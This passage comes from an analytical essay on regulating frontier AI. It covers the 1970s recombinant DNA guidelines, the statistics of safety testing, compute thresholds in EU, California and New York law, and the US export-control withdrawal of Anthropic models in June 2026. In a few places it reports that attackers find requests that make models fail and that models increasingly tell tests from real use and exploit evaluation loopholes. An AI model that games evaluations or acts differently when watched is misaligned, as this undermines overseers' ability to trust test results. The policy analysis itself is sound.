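Biological containment made the bacteria unlikely to survive if they escaped. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which already does poorly in the gut. EK2 was a deliberately weakened strain, and laboratory tests had to show that the inserted DNA had less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the lab, in that strain or any other organism. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals or other realistic settings. Riskier experiments needed higher levels of containment, though more biological containment could partly make up for less physical containment, and vice versa. Inserting a random assortment of primate genes, for instance, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The NIH prohibited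 a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for the deadliest toxins.

EK2 therefore had a property to measure, a test and a pass mark, but no suitable strain existed when the scientists met at Asilomar. Roy Curtiss and his team at the University of Alabama took more than a year to produce one. It depended on nutrients that are scarce in the gut and died on contact with bile. Researchers who needed EK2 had to wait until the NIH certified the strain in 1976. Like the exhaust limits, the guidelines could require something that didn't exist yet because they specified exactly what would count as success.

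The NIH could also relax the guidelines as evidence came in. In 1977 infectious-disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Government scientists then put the DNA of a mouse cancer virus into *E. coli* under P4 conditions and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus was. The NIH lowered many of the requirements from 1978, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

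It is hard to say how much harm the guidelines prevented, because the danger turned out smaller than many feared. But they did let most of the research go ahead under precautions that people could check.

The guidelines also left out many people. They bound researchers with NIH funding, but private companies followed them only voluntarily, and Congress considered several bills to extend them but passed none. Other countries had their own rules, and the Soviet Union was secretly using genetic engineering to develop weapons.

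Some cities filled part of the gap locally. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, a citizens' board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and the city passed its own ordinance in February 1977. Issues in Science and Technology argues from this that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of responsible governance. That seems right about public trust and about who had to follow the rules. But the measures it describes Cambridge adding, a biohazards committee and regular inspections, enforced containment methods that still came from the biologists.

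### What frontier AI has instead

Developers of frontier AI have plenty of safeguards and tests, but no standard of this kind.

| | Aircraft systems | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property to measure | Failures per flight hour | Escape and survival of altered bacteria | Stand-ins, such as test scores |
| Accepted test | Failure analysis, backed by physical tests | Laboratory inspections, survival tests | Many tests, none generally accepted as enough |
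| Pass mark | About 1 in 1 billion for catastrophic failures | Below 1 in 100 million for EK2 | Set by each company, mostly in words |

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. It covers research published before December 2025. It concludes that computer scientists could not at that point give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system would avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

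Safeguards still help. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks have become harder. By the developers' own figures, one common kind of attack succeeded less and less often against models released between May 2024 and August 2025, although the rate remained fairly high. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

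Because each safeguard can fail, developers increasingly use several at once. As with duplicate controls on an aircraft, this approach assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If requests that get past the model's own training also tend to get past the filter, perhaps because the developer trained both on similar examples, the filter adds much less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

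Tests can miss harmful changes in a model's behavior. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models' rates of errors, such as unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A regulator relying on those scores would have missed the change. Tests can also fail to give a clear pass or fail. In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so the developers sensibly added extra safeguards.

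If the science doesn't provide a pass mark, companies have to choose their own. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' safety frameworks and found many commitments too vague to check. They also graded each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas, with a second round of review for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

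These grades are based on documents, so a company that does more than it writes down will look worse than it is. Companies get credit for having a commitment, whether or not it is a good one. SaferAI, which produced the review, had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's grade is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

The reviewers also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A law could therefore achieve a good deal by making every company do what at least one already promises. The company would score 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can borrow governance practices from banks or airlines, but the reviewers suggest that some of the practices needed to analyse the risks of frontier AI may not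 exist yet.

None of the twelve companies stated what probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability. A regulator who wanted to copy the FAA's table could therefore take part of the severity scale from the companies, but none of the probabilities. The companies also set no measurable thresholds for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks.

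### How many clean tests are enough

It might seem that a regulator could fill in the missing column by testing each model enough times. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and a tester tries *n* independent requests, chosen at random from the kind people really send. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the tester can rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for small *p* gives

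*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time, and a claim of less than one in a million needs about three million such trials. For an aircraft's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical testing cannot establish that such software is reliable enough. They also questioned whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, and the same doubt applies to layers of AI safeguards.

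Three million trials are feasible for AI, since a developer can send a model that many requests in a short time. Judging the answers is harder, because people can't read three million of them carefully, and an automatic grader that misses one bad answer in a thousand can't support a claim about a failure rate of one in a million. The model may also change with the next update, and then the trials have to be repeated.

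Above all, an attacker searches for requests that make a model fail, and random testing can miss them. If a model fails on one request in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 random requests has a 90% chance of finding no failures. Anyone who does find such a request can publish it or use it again, and it will work nearly every time. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. A safeguard that fails on 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300.

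Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A clean test record may therefore be weaker evidence of what happens after release than the formula assumes.

### Does mathematics rule out containment?

Some computer scientists are more pessimistic and argue that no amount of research could produce a complete safety test. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors, bases this argument on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

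The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and input, it always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation, and suppose you want to know whether it ever finishes.
3. Write a new program that carries out the calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm only if the calculation finishes. So the harm checker's answer also tells you whether it finishes.
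5. This would work for every calculation, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker.

The proof is sound, but it shows much less than the title claims. It rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. A regulator only needs a checker that never approves a dangerous system, and it can be allowed to answer "I can't tell". If only approved systems may run, such a checker will reject some safe ones, but that drawback doesn't make it impossible to build. Engineers can also design systems that are easy to check. For instance, a program that repeats each step at most a fixed number of times always stops, and we can know this without solving Turing's problem. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a mathematical proof that the core of a small operating system, seL4, meets its specification.

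Turing's result applies to flight software as much as to AI, yet airliners still fly. A NASA page draws almost the opposite lesson from the limits of testing. It argues that because nobody can measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion, engineers should build life-critical systems with formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification.

For AI the obstacles are practical but large. According to Bengio and colleagues, such proofs assume that a model will run under the conditions its developers tested, and the techniques cannot yet handle large models. Somebody also has to specify exactly what to prove, which is possible for "this program never writes outside its own memory", but nobody knows how to do it for "this program never helps a murderer". It may be more promising to prove things about the ordinary software around a model, such as the part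 that decides which networks it can reach. That would help contain a single system but would do little to stop it from sending a user a harmful answer through a permitted channel.

### Writing law without knowing the method

Lawmakers who don't yet have a standard could still write detailed rules, for example that attacks on a safeguard must succeed less than 1% of the time in a named test. Companies would know what to do, and inspectors could check whether they had done it. But the rule would fix today's best guess in law, and developers would have a reason to train their models for that test.

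General-purpose AI makes detailed rules harder still. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares it with AI built for a single job, such as scoring loan applications. A tester of the loan system knows what it is for, which inputs it will get and which answers were right in past cases, and another tester can repeat the work. None of this holds for a model that people use for everything from children's stories to legal documents. Regulators then rely on properties that are easy to measure, such as training compute, and write rules that are broad but shallow. The paper recommends regulating particular uses and their effects instead. That makes sense for loans and hiring, where the user is a company that a regulator can fine, but it helps less against someone who doesn't care which uses are legal.

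A law can impose a broad duty without specifying how to meet it. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it has remained in force through generations of new machinery. A similar duty on AI developers could cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, but what it required would depend on what competent people in the field know how to do. If experts disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, a judge has little basis for a ruling and may have to make it after the harm has happened.

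A third approach is to require developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For frontier AI, as Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can argue that its model isn't capable of a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it were, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models become more capable.

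Safety cases deal with ignorance better than the other two approaches because the developer has to show that its model is safe. If nobody knows whether the model is safe, the developer can't make its case and can't release the model. But this relies on a regulator who is expert enough to spot a bad argument and willing to reject it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI company trying to meet a launch date might do the same.

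In practice, regimes mix these approaches. The binding rule for aircraft is close to a principle ("extremely improbable"), the numbers are in guidance that the FAA can revise without changing the law, and each manufacturer must make its own argument that a design complies. AI law could reasonably take the same form, but engineers would have to supply most of the technical guidance. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, currently leaves much of it to the companies. Large developers must publish their own safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Fines also do little to enforce a framework that says only that the company "may consider" something.

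### A ban needs less, but it still needs something

One objection is that the law can forbid a technology until somebody knows how to make it safe, since a ban needs no safety method. Berg's group reasoned similarly in 1974. David Baltimore, one of its members, recalled that there were certain experiments "we didn't want to see … done at all".

The objection is correct that ignorance about safety is a reason for a ban if the danger is great enough. It would be odd to say that a government may act only once engineers have solved the problem. But a ban needs a boundary. Biologists could name the experiments they wanted to stop, whereas someone who wants to ban AI above a certain level of danger has to say how a developer would know, before training a model, that it will exceed that level. Otherwise the law has to use a stand-in such as training compute, and will stop some harmless models and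 miss some dangerous ones.

A temporary ban also needs a way to end. The NIH guidelines could replace the pause on recombinant DNA because biologists had agreed on what adequate containment would look like. If AI researchers can't agree on that, a pause "until it is safe" will last until political support runs out, whether or not the safety problems have been solved. The value of a pause also depends on what researchers do with the time, and some of what they need to learn may require working with the technology itself. The experiment with the mouse virus helped show that the early fears were exaggerated, and a complete ban on recombinant DNA would have prevented it. An AI ban could make similar exceptions for safety research under strict containment, but someone would have to decide what strict containment means for a frontier model.

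Finally, a ban on new models does nothing to the ones people already use. Those still need safeguards that work.

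## Whether rules can keep pace

A legislature that finds a good safety rule still has to keep it current. Rules for aircraft wings or medicine bottles can last for decades with small amendments, because wings and bottles change slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, so the danger and the best remedy may change while a legislature is still debating a law.

### Too early to know, too late to change

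David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a version of this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses, habits and cities around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

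Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised governments to prefer choices they could reverse, and to look for mistakes early.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert popularised the term in a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. They argued that the law falls behind because legislators write it as though current technology will stay the same, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update it have been getting slower. For example, a 1986 American law let investigators read emails without a warrant once the messages had been on a server for more than 180 days. People downloaded their mail in those days, so a message left on a server that long looked abandoned. Congress kept the rule in place long after people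 began storing years of mail online.

Acting quickly doesn't help much if legislators don't know what to require. In 1838, after the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded and left about 150 people dead or missing, Congress required inspections but didn't define a safe boiler. In 1852, Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days after at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, but left enforcement to local officials. It did not create a central inspection service with uniform standards until 1871.

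In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied both ideas to AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, he writes, models went from hardly producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies, and Congress can take that long over one law. He argues that detailed rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose what they were doing. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests, and worried that governments were already "at least a year out of step".

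If he is right, the period between too early and too late to regulate lasted two years at most. That account is convenient for a company that faced few binding rules in the meantime, but it isn't unreasonable. A detailed law from 2023 might well have failed to cover Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that changed his mind. In 2026 it found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system.

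### The EU AI Act, from proposal to delay

The European Union began work on its AI Act before most people had heard of chatbots that could write essays. The table lists the Act's main dates alongside what leading models could do at the time.

| Date | Stage of the law | Leading models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 writes fluent paragraphs but often loses the thread |
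| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | GPT-4 passes many professional exams |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Models hold spoken conversations and write short programs |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | Experimental models have just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to fine the providers of those models | Models write most of the code at major AI companies |
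| December 2027 | Postponed start for most high-risk uses, such as hiring | |
| August 2028 | Postponed start for high-risk AI inside regulated products | |

Most of the duties on high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Parliament and member governments agreed on new dates in 2026. A company using AI to screen job applicants will therefore have had more than six and a half years between the first draft of the law and the day it must comply.

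Negotiators updated the law before it passed. The 2021 draft sorted AI by what people used it for and placed no duties on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a year later negotiators had agreed on separate duties for such models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The late change reopened arguments that governments thought they had settled.

The postponement had political causes, but it also came from a shortage of agreed safety methods. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, which the European standards bodies hadn't finished writing.

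AI progress also sped up while the EU was legislating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many tests. That score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, after the deal on the AI Act but before the Act entered into force.

### What California and New York require

American states have regulated faster by requiring less of companies. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that turned a narrower bill, SB 53, into one requiring disclosures from the largest companies. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than six months after the amendments.

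New York's RAISE Act is similar, especially after amendments in 2026 that brought it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Same |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
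| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California and New York both require large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and California protects employees who warn the authorities. Developers do not need approval from either state to release a model. Illinois has since passed a similar law, described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

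Supporters see these laws as a way around Collingridge's dilemma. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), argues that acting too soon can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence for later laws to use. This approach is sensible if the later laws arrive in time. On 18 November 2026, the state announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Two other California laws, described in de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, set up certification for independent AI auditors, but the full register of auditors isn't due until January 2029.

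### How a compute threshold goes out of date

All these laws use training compute to define which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York use 10^26, a figure that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had made familiar. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, noted that this was more than any developer had used at the time. They supported such thresholds as a first step, but warned that compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, which is itself only a stand-in for the risk.

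The first stand-in gets worse with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that once took *C* operations takes

*C* ÷ *g*^*t*

after *t* years. Estimates of *g* vary a good deal. The table starts from a model that took 10^26 operations and applies two rates.

| Years later | Operations needed if *g* = 6 | Operations needed if *g* = 3 |
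|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match a model that sat exactly on California's line while staying under the EU's lower line about 15 months later. At the threefold rate it would take about 25 months. Either way, the capability hasn't become any less dangerous. (The real drop may be smaller for modest developers, because some of the improvements work best in very large training runs.)

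A Chinese company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its weights on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, yet DeepSeek-V3 outscored the original GPT-4 on most tests.

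Fixed thresholds can also catch too many models. Developers buy more chips every year, so ordinary models eventually cross a line meant for exceptional ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A regulator with enough staff to review ten models would have to review most of them superficially or not at all.

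Counting the computation used to train a model is also hard. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities could become loopholes. If a developer trains a huge model, uses it to generate training data for a small one, and sells only the small one, regulators have to decide whether the huge model's training counts toward the small one's total. Many chips also do about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones, so two developers could use the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of about two.

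### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the American threshold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). They include some that set new performance records. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about how to measure progress. He credits rapid algorithmic progress.

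SB 53 still covers Anthropic. The law applies to a developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, and "most" implies that some Claude models exceeded it. The developer must then publish a framework. But the law requires a report with a new release only if the model is above 10^26, so a record-setting model below that threshold can come out without one. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A rival that kept all its models below the threshold would have no obligations under the law, however capable those models were. New York's law, which takes effect in weeks, has the same weakness. Many of the Claude models below 10^26 probably still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, though Kaplan's statement doesn't settle that.

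In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on tracking compute, and added that the total includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic wasn't leaving out a large part of the work. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. He had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 for a middle-sized Claude model and now lowered that estimate. If even careful outsiders can be that far off, legislators have little information to use in choosing a threshold.

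The disclosure also weakened an argument that David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, had made earlier that week, on 30 November. He objected that the federal law Anthropic wants, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are less than ten times above it. His worry about small developers is fair, but a threshold high enough to satisfy him would miss most of Anthropic's models.

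Replacing compute with a better technical measure is difficult too. Pachocki had suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. A limit based on loss should go out of date more slowly than one based on a count of operations, because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips.

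But loss doesn't measure what a model learns later, when developers train it on tasks and reward good results. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 to 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more of this later training, which has its own risks. He would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

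### Ways to keep a rule current

Much of the law that applies to AI never mentions it, so it doesn't go out of date in this way. Fraud, computer intrusion and releasing a pathogen are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, as Anderljung and Korinek note. Courts can apply negligence law to products that didn't exist when judges developed that law. General laws like these cover a new model on the day it comes out, but they are much less useful for preventing its release, which usually takes a specific legal power.

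When a law needs a number, an agency can revise it faster than a parliament can. The European Commission can change the 10^25 compute threshold unless Parliament or the member governments object, and it can classify a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk on other grounds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

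Whether an agency should raise or lower the threshold depends on its aim. It should raise the threshold as developers spend more if it wants to watch only the few most advanced models, but lower it as a particular dangerous ability gets cheaper if it wants to keep that ability under supervision. For the first aim, Kumar and Manning propose covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which they expect to include only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This rule would be wrong for the second aim, because it would release a dangerous model from supervision as soon as somebody trained a big enough successor.

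Legislators could instead define the models a law covers by their ability. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, which would have dealt with the efficiency problem directly. Legislators removed the clause under political pressure by the summer of 2024. Industry reasonably objected that a developer may not know how capable a model is until it has trained and tested it. But a law could use compute to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide what happens next.

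Another option is to regulate companies by size. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt most of the small developers Sacks worried about, including any with an unusually efficient and dangerous model. Dollar thresholds also become outdated. SB 1047 applied only if training cost more than $100 million, and analysts expected the cost of a 10^26-operation training run to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029.

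Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private firms do much of the work of updating rules. In their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer in the market must buy supervision from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and revokes the licences of those that fall short. Amodei mentions this arrangement as one way to test frontier models.

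Specialised firms can hire experts and change their methods without waiting for a vote, but developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities the banks issued, and the agencies gave top grades to securities that soon collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by measuring outcomes. This could work for common harms, such as AI systems leaking private data. But catastrophes that have never happened leave no outcomes to measure, so the government would have to return to judging methods.

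These proposals are all forms of adaptive regulation, rules that their makers expect to revise as evidence comes in. The federal guidelines on recombinant DNA worked this way in the 1970s. Other forms include laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, and supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some rules to see what happens. Adaptive rules follow Collingridge's advice about reversible choices, but they make it harder for companies to plan, and every revision gives lobbyists another chance to influence them.

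### Is law really behind?

Some legal scholars think it is misleading to describe law as chasing technology. Lyria Bennett Moses has argued that new technology seldom creates a situation that no existing law covers. More often, it makes an existing rule uncertain, causes the rule to cover too much or too little, or removes the reason for having it. Each problem needs a different solution, and lawyers deal with all of them when society changes for other reasons. On her view, a compute threshold that covers the wrong models is an ordinary drafting problem.

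In a 2018 article, *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Meg Leta Jones objected to the idea that technology moves first and law reacts. She compared how different countries treated the same technologies and found that their legal traditions shaped what people saw as the problem. Julie Cohen went further in *Between Truth and Power* (2019), arguing that law helped create the information economy, for example through intellectual property and rules that shielded online platforms from liability. AI companies likewise depend on law for their contracts, patents and trade secrets, so a government that seems not to be intervening has already made many choices about who may do what.

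These critics are right that delay is often a decision. California's governor could have signed SB 1047 in 2024, and the EU chose to postpone duties it had already adopted. Calling such cases a pacing problem makes a political choice look unavoidable, which suits anyone who would prefer no rules. But the efficiency calculation doesn't depend on why past rules were delayed. If the computation needed for a capability can fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in little more than a year, whoever maintains the threshold has to revise it at least that often.

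### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek considered what the US government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They were unsure it could do anything. Officials had some emergency and consumer-protection powers, but none designed for this purpose. Two and a half years later, the department used its power over exports to take two models off the market.

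In April 2026, Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order. It called for a voluntary clearing house in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share information about software flaws, and a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's statement that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president couldn't have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

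On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, the version of the model Anthropic had released to the public. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. An online service can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why the models became unavailable to everyone. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days.

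By then the government had also influenced a second company's release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that officials were setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same point on the day of the release. OpenAI complied but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a general release around 8 July.

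The government could move this fast because it already had the legal authority. The main American statute on export controls, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual requirements for public notice, public comment and ordinary judicial review. Congress designed it for urgent questions of national security. A new licensing law for AI would have taken at least months. Just Security had pointed out the need for authority from Congress, but officials could rely on the existing statute.

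The features that made the power quick to use also left companies and the public with little protection. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what a model must do to pass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Axios described a shadow policy in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules. RANE saw a risk to American innovation and an opening for Chinese competitors.

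Anthropic's history with the administration made the lack of rules more troubling. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the two were in court over it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar, but objects that outsiders can't tell whether it was legitimate. It argues that with secret criteria, a president could let one party's campaign use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival his family had invested in release its own.

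Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but not in this form. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to four kinds of risk, base decisions on outside testing, and include protections against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

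A temporary power needn't be much slower than the one officials used in June. American federal judges can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Under the same limit, the order against Anthropic would have expired on 26 June, and the government would have had to give a court its reasons five days before the models came back.

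## Controlling the inputs: fissile material, synthetic DNA and AI chips

The Commerce Department could take Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 because one company held them. A government can also act earlier, by controlling an input needed to build a dangerous technology. Building a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and developing frontier AI takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. If only a few companies sell the input, a government can regulate them instead of watching everyone who might misuse it.

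Such a control usually works like this:

1. A buyer orders the input from a supplier.
2. The supplier checks the item (is it on a list of dangerous ones?) and the buyer (who are they, and what do they want it for?).
3. The supplier fills the order, refuses it, or applies to a government for a licence. It may also have to report suspicious requests.
4. A refused buyer gives up, tries another supplier, finds a substitute, steals the input or learns to make it.

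How well a control works depends largely on the fourth step, because refusing a buyer achieves very little if the buyer then goes to a less careful supplier. Controls therefore work best on a scarce input that builders need and can't replace, that outsiders can detect and count, and that few suppliers make.

| Condition | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary? | Yes, for any nuclear weapon | For some routes to a dangerous pathogen | Yes, in large numbers for training |
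| Scarce? | Yes, though uranium ore is not | No, and getting cheaper | Yes |
| Detectable? | Large plants are, small amounts less so | Hardly, once delivered | Large data centres are, single chips are not |
| Countable? | By weight | By order and sequence | By unit and performance |
| Few suppliers? | Yes, mostly governments | No, many companies | Very few at some stages |
| No substitute? | None | Machines that print DNA in the buyer's own lab | Weaker chips, rented chips, better algorithms |

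### Uranium and the plan of 1946

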